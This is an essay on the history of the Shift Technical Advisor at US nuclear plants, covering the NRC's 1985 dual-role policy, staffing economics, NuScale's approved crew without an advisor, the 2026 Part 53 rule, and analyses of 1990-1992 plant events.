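The NRC's *Policy Statement on Engineering Expertise on Shift*, published on 28 October 1985, gave utilities two options. Under Option 1, a plant could drop the separate STA from a shift if one of the senior operators already required on that shift was also qualified as an STA. Under Option 2, it could keep a dedicated STA. A plant could use one option on some shifts and the other on the rest.

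A dual-role STA needed a senior operator's licence for the plant, the training in accidents and plant behaviour that the NRC had required of STAs since 1980, and one of four educational qualifications:

- a bachelor's degree in engineering;
- a professional engineer's licence, obtained by examination;
- a bachelor's degree in engineering technology that included courses in the physical, mathematical or engineering sciences;
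- a bachelor's degree in a physical science that included courses of the same kind.

The 1982 draft required only a degree in engineering or "a science". Lewis asked whether zoology would qualify, and Merschoff replied that the staff had discussed zoology and biology at length.

The dual role had stricter qualifications than the separate post. A dedicated STA could have the "equivalent" of a degree, but a shift supervisor needed a degree or an engineer's licence to take the combined job, however much he had studied and however experienced he was. Commissioner Thomas Roberts dissented over the degree requirement.

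The NRC preferred the dual role, ideally with the shift supervisor as the STA. Harold Denton sent the policy to every utility in February 1986 with a covering letter, the NRC's *Policy Statement on Engineering Expertise on Shift (Generic Letter No. 86-04)* (1986). He described combining the shift supervisor and STA roles as the "eventual goal". He gave the utilities 90 days to explain how they were providing engineering expertise, what they accepted as equivalent to a degree, and whether they planned any changes.

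Denton also told plants that kept a dedicated STA that the NRC wanted these advisors to rotate with a shift, review the plant's logs, take part in handovers and training, and keep up with how the plant was configured. This would deal with the Ginna problem, because an advisor who has followed the plant all day has more to contribute than one who has just walked in. It would also make the advisor less independent of the crew, since both would hear the same handovers and probably start an event with the same assumptions.

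Four commenters on the policy warned that combining the advisor's job with an operator's would turn the advisor into one more operator. The NRC answered that plants now had a second senior operator on every shift.

The answer is weaker than it looks, because the NRC had added the second senior operator for another purpose. Dircks (1982) put the staffing rule to the commissioners in *Proposed Rulemaking Concerning Staffing at Nuclear Power Plants*, explaining that the shift supervisor needed to be free to move about the site while another senior operator stayed in the control room. A plant with one reactor therefore had to have two senior operators on shift whenever the reactor was running. If one is elsewhere in the plant and the other is directing the operators, neither is free to assess an accident.

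### What the crew does when an event begins

At a plant with one reactor, the staffing rule requires at least two senior operators and two reactor operators. One senior operator is the shift supervisor, and the other, who might be called the assistant shift supervisor, runs the control room. Suppose a pump fails and the reactor shuts down automatically. The reactor operators make their immediate checks and start working the controls, and the assistant directs them through the emergency procedure. The rest of the response depends on whether the shift supervisor or the assistant is the STA.

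If the supervisor is the STA, as the NRC prefers, nobody has to hand over command. The supervisor comes to the control room, if not already there, and leaves the assistant to direct the operators. The supervisor then has to follow the plant's overall condition, check whether the crew's explanation accounts for all the readings, and change the response if it doesn't. This is difficult because the shift supervisor at US plants normally also runs the emergency response until managers arrive, which means classifying the event and making sure someone notifies the authorities.

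If the assistant is the STA, the assistant must brief the supervisor, who takes over the direction of the control room as well as overall command, before the assistant can stop directing the operators. By that time the assistant, who has been directing them since the alarm, has probably made the diagnosis that an STA is supposed to check.

If the shift supervisor is out in the plant, the crew has to wait for him to return. Ward told the 1982 meeting that at most plants a shift supervisor might be out of the control room for a major part of the shift. Another committee member, Jeremiah Ray, expected the supervisor could be back within minutes. Until then, the remaining senior operator directs the crew and diagnoses the problem alone, the combination of duties the NRC staff had objected to in August 1979.

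Crocker thought having a third senior operator at LaSalle avoided this problem. Ward immediately saw that the general policy would not avoid it, and said that an STA who was one of only two senior operators would have to be involved in the operation. He favoured the merger anyway, because he thought the gain in authority was worth more than the detachment.

### Was it about money?

In its policy statement, the NRC justified merging the advisor's job with a licensed operator's on grounds of competence and acceptance. A common explanation is that utilities wanted to save the cost of an extra engineer. The arguments over the staffing rule show the utilities' own reasons more clearly.

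A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post filled at all times takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for leave, illness or training. Plants therefore use five or six crews. With five, each person averages 33.6 hours a week on shift, which leaves 6.4 hours for everything else, while six crews reduce the average to 28 hours and leave 12 for leave and training. Shean considered six crews essential at Maine Yankee.

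Removing one post from every shift therefore eliminates five or six jobs. Merschoff told the ACRS subcommittee that an experienced senior operator earned $35,000 to about $65,000 a year, and that overtime could make up as much as a third of the higher figure. Six people at those rates would have cost $210,000 to about $390,000 a year in pay, though young engineers were presumably paid less.

Whether a merger counts as a saving also depends on what the plant would otherwise have had. At a plant with one reactor, the minimum numbers in the control room crew on each shift were as follows:

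| | Senior operators | Reactor operators | Dedicated STA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical requirement in 1980 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Staffing rule with a dedicated STA | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Staffing rule with a dual-role STA | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

A utility that merged the jobs could thus comply with the staffing rule without adding anyone to the shift. When the NRC asked utilities how they would meet the new staffing numbers, the owners of 13 reactors, or 17% of those operating, proposed that an STA with a senior operator's licence should count for both posts. Others said in public comments that the second senior operator should be allowed to replace the STA. Merschoff summarized their view as saying that two reactor operators, a senior operator, an STA and a shift supervisor were "getting a little bit ridiculous".

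The utilities complained more about finding senior operators than about paying them. Shean, speaking for 19 utilities, said that Maine Yankee had recently lost three of its six experienced shift supervisors within three weeks, two of them to a new plant in California. One operator had left the industry and was catching lobsters. New rules on training, examinations and overtime had increased the need for senior operators, and Shean had more of them on his training staff than on some of his shifts. One recruiting letter offered operators about 20% more than they were earning. Catton was unsympathetic, and said that utilities weren't known for paying a living wage unless someone forced them to.

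In those conditions it was tempting to give operating duties to an STA who had a senior operator's licence. At three workshops that the NRC held between December 1981 and May 1982, 60 utility employees discussed staffing and training. They reported high turnover and the strain of overtime and shift work, and they suggested adding positions to the crews. Some suggested another senior operator "as opposed to an STA", because they thought a senior operator would be more useful than an engineer who couldn't operate the plant.

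The early examples also look more like responses to a shortage than attempts to cut the payroll. LaSalle had as many people on each shift as it would have had with a separate STA, and Crocker said that its owner had used senior operators mainly because they were available and it preferred them to newly hired engineers. Duke's arrangement saved no posts either. At Trojan, in Oregon, the owner applied to the NRC, in *License Change Application 97 for amend to License NPF-1*, to let qualified people serve as senior operator and STA at once. The change would have let Trojan run a shift with one fewer person, but a utility might also have wanted it simply because it trusted its senior operators more.

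Merging the two jobs could also be expensive. A dual-role STA needs a senior operator's licence and nearly always a degree, and a plant needs five or six of them to cover every shift. A utility whose senior operators had mostly come up from high school or the navy would have had to send them to college or spend years training graduates as operators. A dedicated engineer might well have been cheaper for that utility.

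Cost was part of the case for merging the jobs, mainly because the merger spared utilities a fifth person on each shift just when the NRC was demanding another senior operator. But Ward and Lewis, who didn't have to pay for the extra staff, argued from competence more forcefully than the utilities did, so that argument can't be dismissed as a pretext for saving money. Both sides lacked evidence. Shean said that Maine Yankee was moving away from the STA towards a "shift engineer", who would eventually hold a senior operator's licence. When Catton asked whether any study supported the utilities' position, Shean said that they had "just our personal evaluation". The NRC was still studying the STA.

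### The end of the degree proposals, and the post today

In January 1986, three months after publishing the policy, the commissioners told their staff to prepare a much stronger measure. According to *Issue 134*, the NRC's summary of the proposal, anyone applying to become a senior operator after 1 January 1991 would have needed a degree in engineering or physical science, with no equivalent accepted. Graduates would have needed two years of experience, including at least one at a similar commercial reactor running above 20% power. People who already had licences could have kept them.

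If the proposed rule had been adopted, every senior operator would eventually have been a graduate, and most plants could have dropped the dedicated STA without recruiting anyone specially. The staff gave the commissioners a set of options in April 1987. On 15 August 1989 the NRC withdrew the proposed rule and instead issued a policy statement on the education of senior operators and shift supervisors. In it, the commissioners said that safety benefits when each shift's team combines academic knowledge, training on the plant and long hands-on experience. They set no new requirement, so a plant could still rely on one person for academic knowledge and others for experience.

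The NRC's standard technical specifications, the template for most US plants, require someone with the qualifications in the 1985 policy statement to advise the shift crew on heat and fluid flow, reactor engineering and plant analysis. Either a senior operator on the crew or an engineer who holds no operating post can qualify. In 2025 and 2026, US plants could still choose between the two, as the 1985 policy allowed, and could choose differently from one shift to the next.

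The number of plants using each arrangement is much harder to determine. The NRC surveyed plants in 1991, but that count is too old to be a good guide to today's crews. Readers usually can't tell which arrangement a plant uses from its licence condition or the job title, because an "STA" may be a licensed senior operator with no other duties that day, as at Duke in 1982, or the supervisor in charge of the shift.

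## The case for doing without an advisor

A plant that gives the advisor's job to a senior operator still has someone on every shift with an engineering qualification and a duty to assess accidents. NuScale Power, an Oregon company that designs small reactors, proposed to run a plant with neither an advisor nor an operator in that role. It argued that designers can do most of the advisor's thinking years before an accident. They can write procedures that work when nobody knows what has broken, build displays that continuously monitor the core, arrange for more engineers to help when the crew calls, and design a reactor that stays safe for days if the operators do nothing.

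Existing plants already have versions of the first three, and the NRC has not let them drop the advisor. In 1993 its staff credited new procedures and better training with significant improvements but still saw a need for an assigned STA at each site, according to *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design* (2021), an NRC staff paper for the commissioners. The case for doing without an advisor therefore depends mostly on the reactor itself.

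### Protecting the core without knowing what broke

Before Three Mile Island, a crew facing an emergency generally had to decide what had happened before it could choose a procedure. A broken pipe had one procedure and a broken steam generator tube had another, so a wrong diagnosis led to the wrong instructions. Plants have since adopted symptom-based emergency procedures, which rely on plant readings, so a crew can use them without knowing the cause of the event.

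A symptom-based procedure could have kept the core covered at Three Mile Island even if the operators had gone on believing that the stuck relief valve was shut. Water boils at a lower temperature when its pressure falls, so the procedure has operators compare the coolant's temperature with its boiling point at the current pressure. They leave the emergency pumps running unless the coolant is safely below that point. The Three Mile Island crew went by the pressurizer level and cut the flow. Under the newer procedure, they would have seen the coolant reach its boiling point and left the pumps on.

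These procedures protect the critical safety functions, which must keep working for the core and the containment building to survive. Westinghouse's version lists six in order of priority: stopping the chain reaction, cooling the core, removing heat through the steam generators, keeping the reactor vessel intact, keeping the containment intact, and keeping the right amount of water in the reactor's loop. A few readings determine the state of each function, which a safety parameter display can show as green, yellow, orange or red. The crew deals with a red function before any orange one. If two functions are red, it starts with the one higher on the list.

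At existing plants, checking these functions is a large part of the STA's work during an emergency, and the STA typically has to gather the readings from several places. The new procedures gave the STA a routine job that a computer can do.

The procedures don't remove judgment altogether. The crew still has to trust the right instruments, notice when the instructions aren't working, and follow them, which crews have sometimes failed to do in real events. The procedure writers also had to guess which readings would matter in accidents that hadn't happened yet.

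### Help from outside the control room

If a crew can keep the core safe without a diagnosis, someone else can make the diagnosis later. Diagnosis is one job of the technical support centre, a room near the control room where a plant's engineers and managers gather in an emergency. They have plant data and drawings, they aren't working the controls, and there are several of them, which is why David Ward preferred an on-call engineering organization to a lone advisor.

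NRC guidance from 1983 called for the centre to be fully operational about an hour after the plant activated it. An hour is too late for the first response, but soon enough to help in an accident as slow as Three Mile Island.

But somebody has to activate the centre. The Three Mile Island crew did not declare an emergency until just before seven in the morning, nearly three hours after the pumps stopped. By then the core had been uncovered for some time. Plants now use emergency action levels, preset conditions that require the crew to declare an emergency whatever it thinks the cause is. The call for help therefore depends less on a correct diagnosis, though the crew still has to notice the reading and believe it.

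### NuScale's plan

NuScale's design runs up to 12 small reactors, called modules, from one control room. In the version the NRC reviewed for the staffing plan, each module produced up to 50 megawatts of electricity. The safety systems are passive, meaning they cool a module without pumps or human action. They keep it in a safe state for at least 72 hours in design-basis events, the accidents the plant must be designed to withstand.

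The ordinary staffing rule would have required up to 12 licensed operators at the controls, one for each fuelled reactor. NuScale first proposed a crew of three reactor operators and three senior operators, one of them an STA with a science degree. It then cut the crew to three and left out the STA. In the approved plan, which NuScale Power (2021) published with the NRC's safety evaluation, one senior operator runs both the shift and the control room, and a second senior operator and a reactor operator work the controls. One of the three may be elsewhere on the site as long as a senior operator stays in the control room and another licensed operator stays at the controls.

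Darrell Eisenhut's 1980 letter set two conditions for dropping the STA, better-qualified senior operators and a better control room, and NuScale argued that its plant met both. The NRC had never decided how much improvement was enough, so its staff instead asked whether a NuScale plant needed an independent source of engineering and accident assessment and, if so, whether it had one other than an STA.

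Much of the staff's answer concerned the display. A computer continuously checks the critical safety functions on every module, alerts the crew when one changes, and directs them to the steps that restore it. It also prompts them to consider whether the plant has reached an emergency action level. The staff accepted this as a substitute for having an STA check the safety functions.

They also relied on how little the operators have to do. No design-basis event requires any operator action. NuScale's risk analysis identified only two important human actions, both for less likely accidents in which several safety systems fail. One operator can carry out either action from the control room. One of the actions is adding water to the containment vessel that surrounds the reactor, and in the most demanding case the crew has about 90 minutes to do it.

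The staff also argued that the 1985 policy's concern with accident assessment did not apply. The policy had defined accident assessment as the immediate actions needed during an event, and the events NuScale had analysed required none. This is a narrow reading, because the staff of 1979 had wanted the advisor for unexpected events, and the analysed events had already been anticipated.

NuScale's own analysis of the STA's work has a similar weakness. The company had originally assigned 32 tasks to the post. It deleted ten, mostly because they were duplicates, and split others to make five more, which left 27. Of these, two were administrative notifications, eight concerned the emergency plan, and 17 were oversight tasks that the control room supervisor also had. NuScale gave those 17 to the supervisor alone and concluded that this added no significant work.

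That is reasonable as a statement about workload. But when two people have the same oversight task, the second is there to catch what the first misses, so an analysis that counts tasks will classify the advisor's main contribution as duplication.

The NRC staff would reply that the second senior operator can check the supervisor's judgment. This operator has the same training as the supervisor and, in the simulator, had time to help, but is also working the controls and has normally been following the event alongside the supervisor from the start. Under Swain and Guttmann's handbook, this probably counts as high dependence, so the second senior operator would share about half of the supervisor's wrong diagnoses.

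### The simulator trials

NuScale tested both crews in a simulator of the 12-module control room. The first trial, in August 2016, used two crews of six, each including an STA. Each crew worked through three scenarios:

- several safety systems failed, and the operators had to add water to the containment to prevent core damage;
- a disturbance affected more than one module;
- much of the plant's automation failed, including the digital systems that control it in normal operation.

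The company's engineers didn't think the third scenario was credible, but used it because it would cover many lesser failures. All the participants had worked as licensed operators at nuclear plants and had some experience with the NuScale design.

Observers timed the required tasks and watched how the crews worked. Participants rated their workload on NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire with a scale from 0 to 100, and answered questions about what the plant was doing. To pass a scenario, a crew had to finish the required tasks within set times and meet its other criteria. Both crews passed all three scenarios.

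The second trial, in May 2019, put two crews of three, with no STA, through three new scenarios. The participants had received 260 hours of classroom training and 120 hours in the simulator for an earlier test of the control room. For this trial, they received another four hours in class and 30 in the simulator. Only three of the 20 events in the new scenarios had appeared in that last round of practice.

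NuScale Power keeps the detailed scenarios confidential, but the NRC staff, who watched recordings of the runs, outlined them. In the first, a module leaked coolant and the crew tried to add water, but the simulator was set up to make this fail, and the core was damaged. In the second, one module had a severe accident while shut down or at low power, and another module also had problems. In the third, an event affected every module, and the crew had to follow procedures to shut them down by hand, with no time pressure.

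The crews finished every timed task within its limit. Across all the runs, the operators left only one task undone, an administrative job with no deadline that they put aside to deal with a problem on one of the modules. Average workload scores were 18 for the supervisors and 21 and 13 for the two operator positions. A supervisor gave the highest single score, 80, for frustration during the accident that nobody could stop.

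Before the second trial, NuScale had also put the three-person crews through the 2016 scenarios as a rehearsal. This is the nearest thing to a comparison of crews with and without an STA:

| | August 2016 | Rehearsal | May 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew | Six, including an STA | Three, no STA | Three, no STA |
| Scenarios | Three | The same three | Three new ones |
| Timed tasks finished within the limit | All | All | All |
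| Average score on questions about the plant's state | 93% | 93% | 97% |

Workload in the rehearsal was also much the same as in 2016. Performance therefore barely changed when NuScale removed half the crew, including the advisor.

That is good evidence that three people can handle the work, but weaker evidence about the advisor, because the 2016 crews did so well that an STA had little to improve. The rehearsal was also not tightly controlled, since participants could have found the old scenarios on a company drive, although NuScale and the NRC staff both thought it unlikely that anyone had looked.

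### Did the trials go beyond the procedures?

A diagnosing engineer would matter most in an event that the procedures don't fit, or one that looks like something else. The available descriptions suggest that the trials included few such events. NuScale had a computer pick tasks at random from a list of high-workload tasks in its own analysis, then built the scenarios around them. This was a sensible way to test whether three people would be overwhelmed, but the designers already knew about every task on the list.

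The automation failures are a partial exception. Losing controls and readings can mislead a crew, and NuScale meant the 2016 scenario to test whether operators could still detect an accident. The questions about the plant's state would also have exposed some misunderstandings. But neither NuScale nor the NRC reported a run designed to lead the crew to a plausible but wrong explanation and see whether anyone noticed.

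There were also very few runs. If crews settled on a wrong diagnosis in one run out of 20, there would still be about a 74% chance of seeing none in six runs.

For situations outside the procedures, the NRC staff reasoned that the operators would have time to call plant engineers, the emergency organization or other experts without endangering the reactor. NuScale's trials covered only the licensed operators in the control room, so they provide no evidence of how well calling for help would work. The argument is plausible for a plant that can stay safe for 72 hours without operator action, but it would be much weaker for one where the crew has to act in the first ten minutes.

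It also assumes that the operators know they need help. The Three Mile Island crew was sure of its diagnosis when it throttled the pumps. Showing that a NuScale crew doesn't have to do anything in a design-basis event doesn't show that the crew won't do something harmful.

### Approval, with reservations

The NRC staff approved the plan on 26 May 2021. They said that better operator training justified dropping the STA only in combination with the reactor design and the displays. A plant owner who wants to use the plan must ask for an exemption from the staffing and training rules and show that the plant still requires no operator action in design-basis events, has only the two important human actions, and keeps the displays that the staff relied on. If the crew took on other work, such as firefighting or directing refuelling, the owner would have to reassess the workload.

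The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the group of outside advisers that had argued over the dual-role STA in the 1980s, gave its support five days before the approval. *NuScale Topical Report* (2021), the committee's letter to the NRC's staff, cites the passive safety features, the displays and the simulator results. The committee called the decision a major departure from decades of regulation and warned that it could set a strong precedent.

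It also made two recommendations that fit awkwardly with its support for doing without an advisor. It wanted independent engineers to supplement the minimum crew during the first startup and the rise to full power, until people had experience running several modules together. It was also concerned that a computer-driven display could make operators over-confident, so it asked for training drills in which the display failed completely and others in which it failed partially and confusingly. A second opinion would be most useful to a crew when the display is partly wrong.

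In *Perspective on an Independent Shift Technical Advisor*, attached to the letter, committee member Dennis Bley agreed with dropping the STA at NuScale but nowhere else. He thought the staff had dealt very well with education and workload but hadn't addressed the value of an independent observer or of a second person checking the critical readings.

The staff knew of simulator research at Halden, in Norway, in which advisors who sat with the crew fell into groupthink, the tendency of a close group to ignore information that doesn't fit its view. The staff discounted the finding because no harm had followed in the experiment. Bley answered that this was luck. He compared the staff's reasoning to the reasoning before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, when managers and engineers treated partly eroded seals as proof of a safety margin because the seals hadn't yet failed completely.

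Bley accepted NuScale's plan because the crew has a simple fallback. If a module becomes confusing or takes up too much attention, operators are trained to shut it down without first working out what is wrong, leave it to cool passively and look after the others.

This is the best argument for doing without an advisor. It is stronger than the staff's argument from the displays because shutting down and cooling passively is safe under nearly any diagnosis, while even a good display can mislead. Shutting down protects a crew that is confused, or cautious enough to do it anyway. It helps less when the crew feels sure of a wrong explanation, though the automatic systems would still protect the core unless the operators interfered with them.

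### The 2026 rule for new reactors

The NRC staff expected other companies to ask for the same treatment and planned to judge each request on its merits. The NRC has now written a general requirement for plants licensed under 10 CFR Part 53, regulations that took effect on 29 April 2026. Part 53 is meant for many kinds of advanced reactors and doesn't fix the crew size. Each applicant proposes a staffing plan, which must explain how the people on shift will have access to engineering expertise.

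The expert needs a four-year technical degree but does not have to be on the shift, or even on the site. In its replies to public comments, the NRC (2026) said the expert's purpose is to give operators technical support in situations their training and procedures don't cover. The requirement applies even to plants designed so that safety never depends on human action.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade association, objected to two parts of the proposal. It read the proposal as requiring the expert to be on shift continuously, and cited the NuScale decision as evidence that this was unnecessary. It also argued that operator training since Three Mile Island was a better foundation for critical thinking in a nuclear plant than a degree.

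The NRC answered that remote help was already allowed, but it kept the degree requirement. It relied on its 1989 policy statement, in which the commissioners had said that each shift needed some people with an "innate understanding" of how the whole plant behaves, and that a degree course provides this kind of knowledge. Such a person could assess the causes of a new kind of incident. NuScale had told the NRC in 2020 that having nobody on shift with a technical degree would make no difference, and the staff had accepted a crew without one. Part 53 requires that the crew be able to reach a graduate, who need not be in the control room.

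Commenters also asked how soon the expert had to be available. The NRC defined the response time as the time someone on the site needs to reach the operators, or the time someone elsewhere needs to answer their request. Its reply gave no limit in minutes, unlike the 1979 rule for on-call STAs, because an acceptable time depends on the design.

An expert who waits to be asked can do little about a mistake the crew hasn't noticed. The off-site expert has the independence that supporters of a dedicated STA wanted, but isn't watching the event unless the plant's owner arranges it. The NRC's reply doesn't prevent an owner from giving a remote engineer live readings and telling that engineer to call the control room when something looks wrong, but the requirement as the NRC explained it doesn't demand this.

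After a commenter pointed out a gap in the proposed rule, the NRC strengthened the fallback that Bley had relied on. It required licensed operators at every Part 53 plant to be able to start an immediate shutdown from wherever they are working. It rejected another commenter's request that one person on each shift have authority over all operations, calling this too restrictive. A Part 53 plant might therefore have neither an STA nor a traditional shift supervisor.

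Part 53 does not remove the STA from plants licensed under the older regulations, Parts 50 and 52. Those plants include all the large reactors now running in the United States.

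## Did advisors catch the crew's mistakes?

The most detailed evidence comes from the NRC's study of 17 plant events between 1990 and 1992, in which the analysts wrote about "fresh eyes". None of their accounts describes an STA talking a crew out of a wrong diagnosis. Other people from outside the crew did so twice, once an engineer who happened to be in the room and once a manager. Dedicated STAs had few opportunities, however. The analysts identified one in four of the events they rated, and the crew got the diagnosis badly wrong in only one of those four.

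The NRC's office for analysing operating data usually had a team at the plant within three days of an event. The team spent one to three days interviewing the operators and collecting logs and computer records. The NRC analysts thought they had covered a quarter to a third of the events that seriously challenged crews in that period. Of the events they studied, eleven happened with the reactor at power and six in standby or shutdown. The NRC sent the plants a draft report, dated August 1992, for comment before publishing the final version as volume 8 of its NUREG-1275 series.

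The analysts warned that their analysis was "essentially our expert opinion" and that they had not selected the events at random. They chose events in which people's performance seemed to have affected what happened. If an STA corrected a crew's mistake early enough, there may have been no event to study, so the sample probably understates what good advisors do.

The analysis is also biased in the other direction, because James Reason advised the analysts and they relied on the error-detection chapter of his book when they discussed the STA. They looked at the events with his theory in mind, so their agreement with him isn't an independent test of it.

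### When the advisor was also running the control room

Early on 2 August 1990, a relief valve stuck open at Dresden, a boiling water reactor in Illinois. It released steam into the torus, a ring-shaped pool that absorbs heat. The senior operator directing the control room had a degree and was also the STA. He concluded that the valve was open, although its position lights suggested otherwise, and told the shift supervisor. The supervisor took over directing the crew, and the senior operator switched to his STA role.

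He then spent much of his time telephoning the authorities. Two more senior operators, the shift foremen, were out in the plant. The crew shut the reactor down by hand, but the supervisor worried about how fast the torus was heating up. Without a procedure, he ordered two valves opened for two minutes to send steam to the turbine's condenser, and nobody challenged the order. The reactor cooled by 129 degrees Fahrenheit in an hour, when the normal limit was 100. According to the NRC analysts, the torus would have stayed well below its temperature limit without this step.

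Critics of the dual role had predicted something like this. The person meant to check the supervisor had just been running the control room and then had other work to do. Having extra senior operators didn't solve the problem either. Dresden had four on shift, and the supervisor still made the decision alone.

But the dual-role STA had made the most important diagnosis of the night before he switched roles. A dedicated STA would have been no more help if assigned to the telephone. He might also have shared the supervisor's worry about the torus. In simulator training, a stuck valve usually began a much worse accident, in which the reactor failed to shut down and the torus really was in danger. The operators had never practised responding to a stuck valve alone through to the end.

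Monticello, in Minnesota, had the arrangement the NRC preferred. The shift manager, the most senior of the senior operators, was also the STA. In June 1991 the crew abandoned a startup to repair a leaking relief valve. The fuel was giving off little decay heat, and the plant's steam systems were removing more than it produced, so the reactor water cooled. In this kind of reactor, cooler water speeds up the chain reaction. When the operator paused while inserting the control rods, the power rose until the reactor shut down automatically.

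The crew had alarms and readings that showed the cooling, but didn't react to them. Others in the control room were busy preparing for people to enter the containment. The NRC analysts thought that another person, free of shift duties and paperwork, might have prevented the event, which is a reasonable guess. A reactor operator then returned from elsewhere in the plant and suggested closing the main steam valves to limit the cooling. His suggestion is better evidence that someone seeing the situation afresh could help, though his job did not require an engineering degree.

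The other four events with dual-role STAs were all at plants owned by Commonwealth Edison, Dresden's owner:

- At Braidwood in October 1990, engineers who had been at work for 17 to 19 hours were running two tests at once. They had a valve opened before someone else had closed another, and about 600 gallons of hot reactor water escaped, burning a worker's arm. The senior operator in the control room didn't know that two tests were under way.
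- At Quad Cities that same month, an operator withdrew control rods to raise the pressure without watching the reactor's power, which rose sharply and triggered an automatic shutdown.
- At Quad Cities in September 1991, part of a valve broke off and obstructed one of the main steam lines. Power jumped from 83% to 98%, and the crew missed it for more than three hours.
- At LaSalle in April 1992, an operator got a foreman's permission to override an automatic isolation signal, which he took to be false. Water was in fact escaping through a relief valve. About three minutes later the crew confirmed the leak, and the foreman and the dual-role STA agreed to let the isolation go ahead.

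These are poor tests of whether an STA can correct a diagnosis during an emergency, because the errors at Braidwood and at Quad Cities in 1990 caused the events. Braidwood was also in cold shutdown, when the NRC's post-accident rule didn't require an STA.

The second Quad Cities event does expose a weakness in the dual role. A dual-role STA is supposed to change jobs when an event begins, but for three hours nobody on the shift knew one had begun. Company policy was for the senior operator to check the panels in detail at the start and end of the shift, and to rely on the reactor operator in between. The reactor operator was the least experienced operator on the shift. Another operator found the problem by chance during a routine test. A dedicated STA who checked the panels every hour would probably have found the problem sooner, though not one asleep elsewhere on the site.

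### When the advisor was a separate engineer

In May 1991, a technician at Diablo Canyon, in California, pulled the wrong fuse, which shut down Unit 1 from full power. Several steam valves then stuck open. The reactor cooled too quickly, its water shrank and the pressure fell, and the emergency pumps started. A leak can also lower the pressure, but the operators understood that the cooling had caused this drop.

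The STA watched the safety parameter display, which showed red, the most urgent state, for heat removal through the steam generators. He told the shift supervisor that the warning was probably false, because three pumps were sending water to the steam generators. This kept the computer's error from misleading the crew. He didn't normally work with this crew, and the NRC analysts thought he was inexperienced, but they judged him helpful.

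In June 1991, a crew at Waterford, in Louisiana, shut down the reactor by hand, and two valves failed open. The plant again cooled too fast, and the crew closed the main steam lines in good time. The on-call STA followed the safety display and told the supervisor what it showed. The operators had practised this kind of event in the simulator, so the STA had no obvious mistake to catch. Any disagreement he had with the crew would be hard to find in the record, because the operators all approved a single statement that he had prepared instead of writing their own.

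*Onsite Analysis of the Human Factors of an Event at Fort Calhoun* (Steinke and Hill, 1992) is the best account of a dedicated STA at work. The event it describes resembled the accident at Three Mile Island.

Late on 3 July 1992, the crew at this Nebraska plant reconnected a repaired inverter, which supplies power to instruments and controls. The inverter's voltage fluctuated, and the turbine's controls lost power. The turbine's control valves closed, so the reactor could no longer get rid of its heat in the usual way. Pressure rose to about 2,430 pounds per square inch. The reactor shut down, and relief and safety valves opened at the top of the pressurizer. Pressure fell and began to recover, but seven minutes after the shutdown it dropped again because one of the safety valves was stuck partly open.

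As at Three Mile Island, water was escaping from the top of the pressurizer, and a level gauge rose while the pressure fell. This time the operator at the reactor controls immediately closed the block valves, in case the relief valves were leaking. The pressure kept falling, so he checked the temperatures in the discharge pipes and a type of flow sensor that plants had added after the 1979 accident. He told his supervisor that a safety valve had stuck open. The crew stopped two of the three high-pressure emergency pumps only after the procedure's conditions for doing so were met.

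The STA was an unlicensed engineer with a year of experience. His main tasks were as follows:

1. He checked the safety functions on the computer and reported that all were satisfactory except containment integrity, which he couldn't assess until some hydrogen analysers were running.
2. He joined the shift supervisor and the other senior operator in choosing between the procedure for a loss of coolant and a broader one for recovering the plant's safety functions. They chose the broader one because the plant had both a leak and an electrical fault.
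3. He checked the safety functions again every ten minutes and kept track of 27 "floating steps", instructions that apply whenever a stated condition arises.
4. He calculated how far the reactor was from being able to restart its chain reaction.

He also helped the supervisor with the notification forms, but making the calls was someone else's job. This left both men much freer than their counterparts at Dresden.

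The STA's work was useful, but an operator found the stuck valve. The operator was helped by better instruments than the Three Mile Island crew had, recent practice with similar accidents and newly revised procedures. The Fort Calhoun event therefore supports the view that training and better control rooms could replace much of the STA's work. It also shows that a dedicated STA can contribute without interfering with the crew.

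The crew ran into one problem when the procedure told an operator to switch off a condensate pump without specifying which one. A recent modification automatically tripped all the pumps except one, and he switched off that one, so the plant lost its condensate flow until the crew restarted the pumps. Steinke and Hill don't mention the STA or anyone else foreseeing this.

A member of the emergency response organization, who had come to the control room to help, prevented a later mistake. The revised procedure allowed the crew to restart a reactor coolant pump before restoring power from outside the plant. The responder knew that this could pull down the voltage and automatically start emergency pumps on the diesel generators. David Ward had wanted to rely on on-call engineers, and this example supports his view. But it happened well into the recovery, when there had been time for more people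 to arrive.

Luck also partly explains why the STA was in the control room at the start. He had come for the shift briefing and stayed while the crew reconnected the inverter.

### Outsiders who did and didn't see the problem

Crystal River, in Florida, is the one event in which a dedicated STA had a serious misdiagnosis to correct. Rosenthal (1992) reports in *Human Performance Study Report Crystal River Unit 3* that on 8 December 1991 the plant was starting up and had reached about 10% power when reactor pressure began to fall slowly. A valve that sprays water into the pressurizer to lower its pressure had stuck partly open, but its indicator showed it closed.

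One operator thought the reactor was cooling and withdrew control rods to warm it, although the average coolant temperature was steady. The reactor then shut down because of the low pressure. An operator blocked the emergency systems from starting automatically for about six minutes, without an instruction from a supervisor or a procedure. Pressure stopped falling only when the crew closed a second valve in the spray line, about an hour after the trouble started.

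The acting operations superintendent, who was there to oversee the startup, suggested closing the valve. He remembered that this was one response to low pressure. According to the NRC analysts, the managers overseeing the startup also noticed that the crew had blocked the emergency systems. The on-call STA was in the control room too, helping with the diagnosis and checking how the crew carried out the procedures. He didn't find the answer, even though one of the plant's procedures included closing the valve. The crew had left that procedure before reaching the step, as the plant's rules allowed.

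On paper, Crystal River had nearly everything critics of the dual role wanted. It had a separate STA, two senior operators with divided duties, and more reactor operators than the rules required. The case is strong evidence that a separate engineer isn't enough. But the person who solved the problem was, like a separate STA, outside the crew. He also had operating knowledge and a position that made people likely to listen to him, so supporters of either kind of STA can cite him as evidence.

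The clearest success for an outside engineer was at Catawba, in South Carolina, on 20 March 1990. After refuelling, the operators were filling the reactor's loop and slowly raising its pressure to 100 pounds per square inch. None of the three gauges they were watching worked, because workers had left the pressure sensors isolated after welding. The pressure rose until a relief valve opened in the residual heat removal system, which cools the reactor when it is shut down. The pressure had reached as much as 455 pounds per square inch in the reactor's loop and 625 at a pump outlet.

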